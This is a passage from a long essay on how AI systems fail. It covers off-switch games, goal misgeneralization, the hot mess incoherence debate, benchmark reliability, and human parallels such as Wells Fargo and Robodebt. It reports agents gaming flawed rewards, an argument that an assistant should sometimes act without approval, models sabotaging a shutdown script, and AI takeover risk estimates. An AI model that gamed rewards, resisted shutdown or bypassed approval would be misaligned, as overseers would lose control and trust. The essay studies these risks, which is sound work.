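The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting some files, written for either an old or a new operating system. Only the assistant can see which code it has, and only the user knows which system is running. New code would crash an old system (−5), while old code on a new system fails to delete the files (−1). Code that matches the system earns +3 on the old one and +5 on the new one. If the four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's best expected payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, they can expect 1.75.

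So an assistant that shares the user's aims completely should sometimes act without permission. Giving the person more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more, and Garber and colleagues found cases in which it made the assistant defer less. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves in a more general setting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Uncertainty about the objective gives a system one reason to hesitate, but does not guarantee that it will.

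### Experiments that separated skill from objective

The arguments so far concern what could happen, but in 2021 researchers began to show trained systems competently pursuing the wrong objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but going right had earned the same score in training as getting the coin.

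To check what the agent was pursuing, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead and so comes closest to an internal error signal. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them, so missing the coin did not register as a loss.

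Langosco and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that breaks down in new surroundings. They asked whether an agent's path is more probable if it came from an agent pursuing some goal or from a device following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid world, an agent that went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed scored 0.07. The method is impractical in large environments because it has to consider every goal an agent might have.

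Shah and colleagues added the case of an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way. The agent kept following and lost more and more reward, even though it could observe its running total. Its training had probably given it little reason to act on that total, because following the expert had worked. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did little harm. A random or idle agent usually scores 0 or 1 on this task, while the agent that skilfully followed the wrong bot scored far below zero.

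Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can recover if it is still learning. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it destroyed nearly all the trees, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that an empty forest never grew back, the agent still cut down every tree and then had nothing left to learn from.

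In those experiments, the reward was right but the agent learned a different objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effects of a wrong reward and how they change as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood-sugar control and a video game, and mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Five of the nine led to poor results on the true objective, and in four of those five, the poor results appeared suddenly once the networks passed a certain size.

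In one of these cases, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed went up, but the average journey became much longer because the people on the slip road never arrived. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this.

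More skill did not always make the results worse. In the video game *Riverraid*, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and judged the results by the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points, so the flawed reward did little damage, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane from moving. Greater capability seems to be dangerous when it allows a strategy that earns reward without serving the real aim, and designers often don't know in advance whether such a strategy exists.

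### What later studies found

A follow-up experiment showed that an agent pursuing the wrong objective can easily appear to have partly learned the right one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the relocated coin in 59 per cent of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have run into it by accident in 55.5 per cent.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how an agent can still learn the proxy when such cases are too rare. In practice, training stops at a policy that is close enough to the best one. Suppose that means scoring within 2 per cent of the maximum, and only 1 per cent of training situations distinguish the proxy from the true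 goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy can then meet that threshold even if it fails completely in all of those situations.

Their remedy is to train on the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse in a maze has learned to run to the corner where the cheese usually is, this method keeps moving the cheese during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal version prevents the problem. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always remove it. The method needs a reward that is correct in the unusual situations, so it would not have helped with the invoices, where only the count was scored.

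These experiments do not establish whether agents generally have stable objectives in unfamiliar surroundings, because the researchers may have picked out striking cases. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with different objects, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. In about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, which suggests that the agents had consistent preferences rather than acting erratically. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second stage did not reward.

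This is good evidence against erratic behaviour in small networks that navigate mazes. It does not rule out erratic behaviour in large language models, whose errors may vary much more from run to run. A stable objective can also be one that researchers would not have guessed. The agents that Brown and Young trained relied more on shape than on colour. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went by colour and chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

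The likely damage also depends on what people let a system do. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that as systems become more capable, people use them more, check them less and give them wider permissions. More capable systems may also be more likely to develop seriously wrong aims without anyone noticing, and they can do more harm if that happens. The essay gives very uncertain guesses of the risk without special precautions. It rates the risk from AI systems that triple the pace of AI research as about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of AI taking over, and the risk from systems just able to automate that research entirely as about as bad as a 25 per cent chance.

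### Understanding what was meant

The most natural objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would know what people meant. An agent that can run an accounts department surely understands that the manager wants money, not just a lower number, and modern language models are much less literal-minded than Wiener's genies and talismans. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) accepts that more capable AI predicts human intentions more accurately, but adds that such AI also optimises a badly specified objective more powerfully.

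Supporters of the wrong-objective view reply that understanding an intention is different from wanting to carry it out. Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot motivate action without some desire. A salesperson, for example, may know that a bonus exists to bring in lasting customers and still sign up people who will cancel within a month. Langosco and colleagues mention evolution, which selected people for the number of their descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love, and learning how evolution works does not make people want more children.

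Hume's theory is controversial, but Bostrom argues that his thesis does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, observes that his answers to critics rely on the possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

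These arguments show that an intelligent system can have bad aims, but not how often training produces one. The objection is therefore more persuasive in a modest form. If a system already understands what people mean, developers may be able to train it to act on that understanding, which is much easier than listing everything people value. Hadfield-Menell's robot relies on a similar approach, since its objective is to serve preferences that it has to learn about.

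"Do what the manager wants" is itself an objective that training may fail to instil. In nearly every training example, the action the manager wants is also the one the manager will approve of. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, shows more generally that if training is ambiguous between two goals, it may produce an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A better understanding of people does not remove the ambiguity, because an agent needs that understanding to win approval as well as to be helpful.

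The office could try to find out which explanation is right by asking the invoice agent whether the manager would be satisfied with forty redated invoices and no money. If the agent answered yes, it might have misunderstood the job, and a clearer instruction could be enough. If it answered no and redated the invoices anyway, it would have understood the intention without acting on it.

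## The view that AI errors are mostly erratic

If the invoice agent redated invoices on one run and wrote polite letters on the next, no single objective would explain both results. Some researchers think AI failures usually look more like this than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. One version of their view concerns where mistakes occur and how confident the system sounds when it makes them. Another concerns what happens when a system repeats a task many times, and whether that changes as systems become more capable.

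### Mistakes in strange places

Human error is fairly predictable. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people tend to err at the edges of their knowledge, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong. People err more when they are tired or distracted, and someone who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know". Many safeguards rely on these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes if they do one task for too long.

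Large language models, in their account, follow none of these three patterns. The models' errors occur at seemingly random times and are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. It sounds equally confident in both cases. A business that wants a model's advice therefore has to check that the model understands what makes a product profitable, and also be sure that it won't make an error about something as basic as what money is.

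Schneier and Sanders concede that some of this strangeness also appears in people. A small change in wording can transform a model's answer, and pollsters see the same effect in human respondents. When asked about obscure places, models tend to answer with familiar names, much as people say the first thing that comes to mind. Some models also retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Many tricks for getting a model to break its rules resemble those that con artists use, such as pretending to be someone else. Others would not fool a person, such as spelling out words as pictures made of typed characters, which one group used to get a model to answer dangerous questions.

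The essay gives examples but no measurements. Its claim about fatigue is the safest, because a model answers the thousandth question of the day with the same network as the first, though it can lose track of what it is doing within one long task. Later studies have tested the other two claims.

### How errors cluster

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) built a test from questions that most people find easy and that at least one AI model had got wrong. They gave 18 recent models 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

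The five best models gave the right answer on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it attempted each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 85.8 per cent on this stricter measure, so they can nearly always do the task but still fail occasionally.

These figures also allow a rough test of whether errors are random. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 per cent of attempts. If each attempt had carried the same independent risk of failure, the model would have got all sixteen attempts right in about 70 per cent of families, because 0.978 to the power of sixteen is 0.70. It actually did so in 92.4 per cent, so its errors were concentrated on particular questions.

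They were also concentrated by subject. Across all the models, about 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading an image, mostly by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, while the other three together accounted for 11.

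So the claim that errors are spread evenly is wrong for these models. Their errors cluster on particular questions, but a model that failed one question was only slightly more likely than chance to fail its close variants. By contrast, someone who can count the mugs in one picture can usually count them in the next. When one of the twelve best models failed a question in a family of four variants, it usually answered the other three correctly in all six runs.

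Arithmetic problems show the same pattern more clearly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on templates in which only the numbers changed, and found that one value could account for most of a model's failures on a template. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81 per cent of the failures on one problem occurred when an area was 35, and for an open-weight OpenAI model, 82 per cent of the failures on another occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7, though a teacher would have no reason to suspect either number.

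AI agents that do longer tasks have their own typical faults. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) checked 800 analyses of AI research agents against a list of 45 failure patterns and found 12,712 instances. Problems with evidence, scientific integrity and depth of thought made up 92 per cent of these, and engineering faults made up the other 8 per cent. The overall distribution of failures was similar across eight combinations of model and supporting software.

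Kelly and colleagues suggest why such errors look random to people. Four people tried each of the 315 questions from which the researchers chose the final set. They did worst on mathematics (76 per cent) and reasoning (77 per cent), and best on images (84 per cent). The models did best on mathematics (98 per cent) and worst on images (83 per cent). The two sets of questions differed, so only the order is comparable. But across finer categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64), so a person's sense of what is easy is a poor guide to where a model will fail.

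Many of the errors were also less bizarre than the claim that cabbages eat goats. An AI judge classed 40 per cent of the failures as near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and a second judge largely confirmed its labels. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model either solved the familiar version of a well-known puzzle, overlooking the detail that the researchers had changed, or accepted a false premise. Small models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one, which resembles a slip.

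The test is limited as evidence about everyday use, because its questions were designed to be hard for earlier models and the researchers removed any that fewer than three of the four people could solve. But it supports part of the erratic view. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got right in some of its six runs and wrong in others. The other half came from questions that it got wrong in all six.

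### Confidence in wrong answers

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate; for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 60 per cent confidence scores 0.36. An overconfident model can therefore do worse than one that always gives 50 per cent, which scores 0.25.

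*ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored 15 models in this way on 200 questions. Two did better than the human tester. Several had reasonable accuracy but still did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably modest confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. The comparison with people is weak because there was only one human tester, but it does show that a model can match a person at judging its own answers.

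Models were still badly overconfident on very hard questions in spring 2026. An encyclopedia entry on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert-level knowledge, reproduces results that Scale AI published in May. The four best models answered 36 to 46 per cent of the questions correctly, and their calibration errors, which measure the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 38 to 51 percentage points. Two weaker models that answered fewer than 5 per cent correctly had calibration errors of 77 and 80 points.

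Models do sometimes signal doubt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures that the judge examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. But Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether the hedging would help a user spot an error.

The comparison also overrates people. When the same researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty instead of saying that there was none. The clerk who granted the withdrawn discount had no doubts either. Overconfidence is a weakness of current models, but it doesn't clearly distinguish their errors from human ones.

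### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. It contradicts the assumption that a system clever enough to be dangerous will also pursue one goal steadily, which underlies many warnings about advanced AI.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes his first evidence, a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations. Five others then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are only impressions, and more intelligent entities may seem less coherent because people find it harder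 to recognise what they are trying to do.

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced impressions with measurements. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and has nothing to do with prejudice. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around the model's own average. Error incoherence is then

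error incoherence = variance / error,

which runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction. The table works this out for four imaginary models that should each produce the number 0.

| Results of four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −2, 2, −2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
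| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The first three models have the same total error. The first consistently misses on the same side, as an agent with a wrong objective might. The second misses by the same amount but in alternating directions, and the third is usually right but occasionally far off. The fourth model is almost perfect, yet its error incoherence is as high as any of the others', because the measure describes the make-up of a model's errors, not their size or frequency.

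Answers to multiple-choice questions have no numerical average, so the researchers use a version of the same split based on probabilities. For coding tasks, they record which automatic checks the model's program passes on each run and compare that record with one in which every check passes.

### What longer reasoning and larger models do

The experiments tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairing real software as an agent (SWE-Bench). The models also answered safety questions, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

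The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the models and kinds of task tested. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the answers with more reasoning were much less consistent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and, for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, slightly reduced error incoherence. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence,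 but an agent can't use averaging to reverse an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent with size on the hardest questions.

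Another experiment tested more directly whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and trained small language models to imitate it. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point. Bias shrank much faster than variance as model size increased, so in this setting the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

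In a blog post about their work, Hägele and colleagues describe the kind of failure they expect. An AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect such failures because a language model produces a long sequence of steps, and small deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. They add that only a tiny share of possible systems of this kind would steadily optimise one goal. That is true, but only a tiny share would write grammatical English either, and training has produced systems that do. The result depends on what developers train for, and they are trying hard to build agents that can finish long tasks.

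### Disputes over the measurements

The word "incoherence" caused much of the argument. In ordinary use, an incoherent person cannot carry out a plan. In the technical sense, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an excellent model is incoherent if its rare errors differ from each other. An early abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models become more incoherent as they reason longer. The revised version applies the word to the models' failures instead and renames the measure "error-incoherence".

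*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* raises a separate objection to the claims about size. It criticizes the abstract for selective emphasis, because error incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent. They still maintain that making models larger will not by itself remove incoherent errors, a claim that is weaker than the original theory but better supported.

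A more damaging criticism came from a reanalysis of their own data. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that in the multiple-choice tests of model size, error incoherence on a single question is roughly

(1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*),

where *m* is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and *g* the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, *m* and *g* are equal and the result is 1, however rarely the model errs. A model that is right in eight runs out of nine therefore gets the maximum score. One that gives the same wrong answer in eight runs and the right one in the ninth scores only 0.125.

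The problem gets worse when researchers combine questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. Suppose a small model answers one question correctly in seven runs out of nine and gives the same wrong answer to a second question in all nine. It departs from its usual answer twice and errs eleven times, so its error incoherence is 2/11, or 0.18. A larger model gets the first question right in eight runs and the second in all nine. It departs from its usual answer once and errs once, so its error incoherence is 1. The larger model is more consistent in the ordinary sense, yet its score is more than five times as high.

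Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. This largely undermines the evidence from those families that larger models become more erratic.

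The finding about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and lower accuracy would tend to push the score down, not up. But the greater scatter in longer attempts could still come from the questions rather than from anything peculiar to the models. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can support several. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question does not rule this out. Whatever its cause, the scatter is a problem for anyone who has to rely on the answers.

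Variation can also have innocent causes, such as a model reading an ambiguous question in different ways or having no preference between the choices. Graham and colleagues recall tests in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. The resistance largely disappeared when other researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

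To rule out such causes, they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and an AI judge sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold at the same time. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Even the least consistent model took only one position on 71 per cent of the questions.

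These results make it hard to maintain that AI errors are erratic in general, but they do not refute the finding about long tasks, because the questions needed only short answers and most of the newer models ran with reasoning switched off. The authors also warn that a model with a low score is not necessarily coherent.

The same test gave a very different result for models deliberately trained on narrow bad habits, which safety researchers use as stand-ins for an AI with bad aims. When asked 20 times who it was, one such model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts. Asked about unintended goals, it sometimes said that it wanted power and sometimes that it broke rules for the good of the world. A model like this may give many alarming answers without having any stable aim. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data restored consistency in the two models where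 researchers tried it, so the confusion may come from the narrow training rather than from bad aims as such.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to far more capable systems. Trends in small language models have often held for much larger ones, which gives the extrapolation some support. But the models that imitated the descent program had at most about 5 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and they missed the target because they lacked skill. Their bias is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has the skill but pursues a different goal. Bias in these experiments also includes every consistent error, whether it comes from ignorance, a bad habit or a wrong objective. For example, a model that always names the wrong capital of Australia has high bias even though it isn't pursuing any goal.

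### When the target itself is wrong

The hot mess paper is also less opposed to the wrong-objective view than its title suggests. Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded had no serious flaw on the tasks they used. This matters because they expect greater capability to reduce variance and other bias, but not the bias that comes from misspecification, meaning flaws in what training rewards.

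Suppose a flawed target gives a series of models a fixed bias of 2, for a squared bias of 4, and they have no other bias. If variance falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.25 across successive models, total error falls from 8 to 5 and then to 4.25, while error incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to about 0.06. Almost all the remaining error is then systematic, so the later models would look like competent agents with the wrong objective, whereas the early ones would have looked erratic.

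For this reason, Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals relatively more important. They consider it less likely that a model will steadily pursue a goal nobody trained it for. The invoice agent had a badly specified goal, since it did what its instruction asked. If the office replaced it with a more reliable agent and kept the same instruction, the office could expect to find redated invoices more often.

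## The view that people and AI systems fail in similar ways

People who hold this view think the usual contrast compares everyday human absent-mindedness with the most striking AI failures. Human staff could also redate forty invoices if their manager rewarded a low count of overdue invoices and never asked how they had achieved it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Social scientists described the problem with proxies long before language models existed. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. He was writing about attempts to manage the British economy through the money supply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

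In 1976, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which become a worse measure of what pupils know once teachers teach to them. Under Goodhart's law the number stops being informative, and Campbell's law adds that the work itself suffers, both of which happen when people redate invoices.

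### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo set goals for how many accounts, cards and other products its retail staff sold, and ranked regions and branches by their results. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that managers commonly called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

Many Wells Fargo employees met their sales targets by opening accounts that customers did not need or had not agreed to. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2016), the bank's own analysis found more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised.

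The bank checked quality by tracking the share of new accounts into which customers paid money, since an empty account may be an unwanted one. This share fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. But from 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if the share in their district fell below 85 per cent, so the check became a target too. Some employees moved money between a customer's accounts, or deposited their own money, to make new accounts look funded. Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might be dissatisfied. The head of the Arizona region told a manager to stay above the required level, by then 87.5 per cent, and reminded the manager of the "opportunity costs" of getting every account funded.

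People inside the bank saw the problem early. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of staff manipulating sales had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the retail division, wrote in an email the same year that a bank that rewarded daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". But she kept the sales goals even when regional leaders told her they were too high. When senior executives learned in 2013 that the division was dismissing about 1 per cent of its staff for sales misconduct, they took this as evidence that nearly everyone else was honest. The directors pointed out that the figure covered only employees the bank had caught.

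The misconduct continued until 2016. In a settlement announced in 2020, the bank admitted that the division's top managers had known about it as early as 2002 and had blamed individuals instead of the sales model (Department of Justice, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*).

This resembles the invoice case in most respects. The goals were a poor proxy for the bank's long-term interests, and much of the organisation pursued them energetically. But the employees had generally noticed the conflict between the target and its purpose, and acted against their own judgement. Most of those the bank dismissed admitted the misconduct during the investigation, and they blamed pressure from managers more often than the prospect of a bonus.

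### An averaging rule in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, applied a bad rule partly by computer. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The scheme compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not supply old payslips to explain the difference, the system often spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

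Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and correctly claims benefits for the other half, while out of work. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system applies that average to each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing, and they are told to repay benefits they were entitled to. The arithmetic is correct, and the method gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular earnings.

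When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Before the scheme, staff looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year; at its peak, the automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week.

Officials had plenty of warning. A royal commission, which in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", found that government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention the problem. Front-line staff complained about false debts once the scheme was running. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging did not prove that a debt existed, and the department neither appealed nor changed its practice. The following year a law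 firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, but officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, when it faced a court challenge it expected to lose.

Robodebt's computer system worked as programmed, though the scheme is sometimes described as a computer error. People chose the rule and defended it for more than four years. The scheme is good evidence that an institution can pursue a wrong objective while most of its parts work normally, although many of the people involved had doubts.

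### What Milgram's volunteers noticed

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the classic evidence that individuals will carry out harmful instructions. In the version he published in 1963, an experimenter at Yale told each of 40 men to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the stranger was working with Milgram. Twenty-six of the men, or 65 per cent, continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Many of them clearly had something like an error signal, because they sweated, trembled or protested, but they kept going.

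Later researchers have challenged the conclusion that people simply obey orders. The 65 per cent comes from one version of the experiment, and the figure was about 44 per cent in a later analysis that pooled 21 versions. The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied Milgram's recordings and papers, found that the experimenter often departed from the script to put more pressure on people. She also found that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real, and that those who believed in them were more likely to stop. Direct orders were the least effective way to make volunteers continue, and Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that those who continued did so mostly because they believed in the scientific purpose of the study.

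These criticisms weaken Milgram's account of obedience, but Haslam and Reicher's explanation fits the third view at least as well, because it describes people who work hard for an objective they have accepted. Participants were also much less likely to obey when two other people posing as volunteers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 continued to the end.

### Missing what is in the document

The other half of the argument is that AI systems also show something like inattention. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some can now accept a million tokens at once, but they do not use all of that text equally well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of between 8,000 and a million tokens. Overall scores for the whole range were on average 24.3 per cent lower than those for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6's score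 fell by only 8.5 per cent, while the worst model's fell by 60.5 per cent.

The decline depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2's score for retrieving specific items from a text fell from 88 to 47, but it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in the text. The average somewhat overstates inattention, because the testers cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit, so some errors may reflect text the model never received.

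Where information appears in a text also matters, as Schneier and Sanders noted. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of options. All three were least accurate when the sentence they needed was near the middle of the text. The United Nations University compares this pattern with people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a series best.

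When models miss something in a document, they sometimes invent an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models' answers to questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, median accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower, and most models were more likely to invent answers about things that were not in the documents. One model did not get worse. An agent given a year of an office's correspondence to read might therefore overlook a memo from July or cite one that does not exist.

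### Errors that lead to more errors

Long tasks cause trouble even when a model has all the information it needs. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, and never corrects an error, its chance of finishing *t* steps without one is *p* to the power of *t*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length of task, *H*, at which its chance of success falls to *s*:

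*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing about 693. Lapses of attention are not needed to explain why long tasks fail, and a small improvement in reliability makes much longer tasks possible.

But the formula assumes a constant error rate, and Sinha and colleagues found that the rate rises. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly, but the best model in the initial test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error.

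To find out why, the researchers wrote false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as that share rose, so length alone could not explain the decline. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. This is probably because models learn during training to continue a text in the most probable way, and another wrong total is a plausible continuation of a series of wrong totals.

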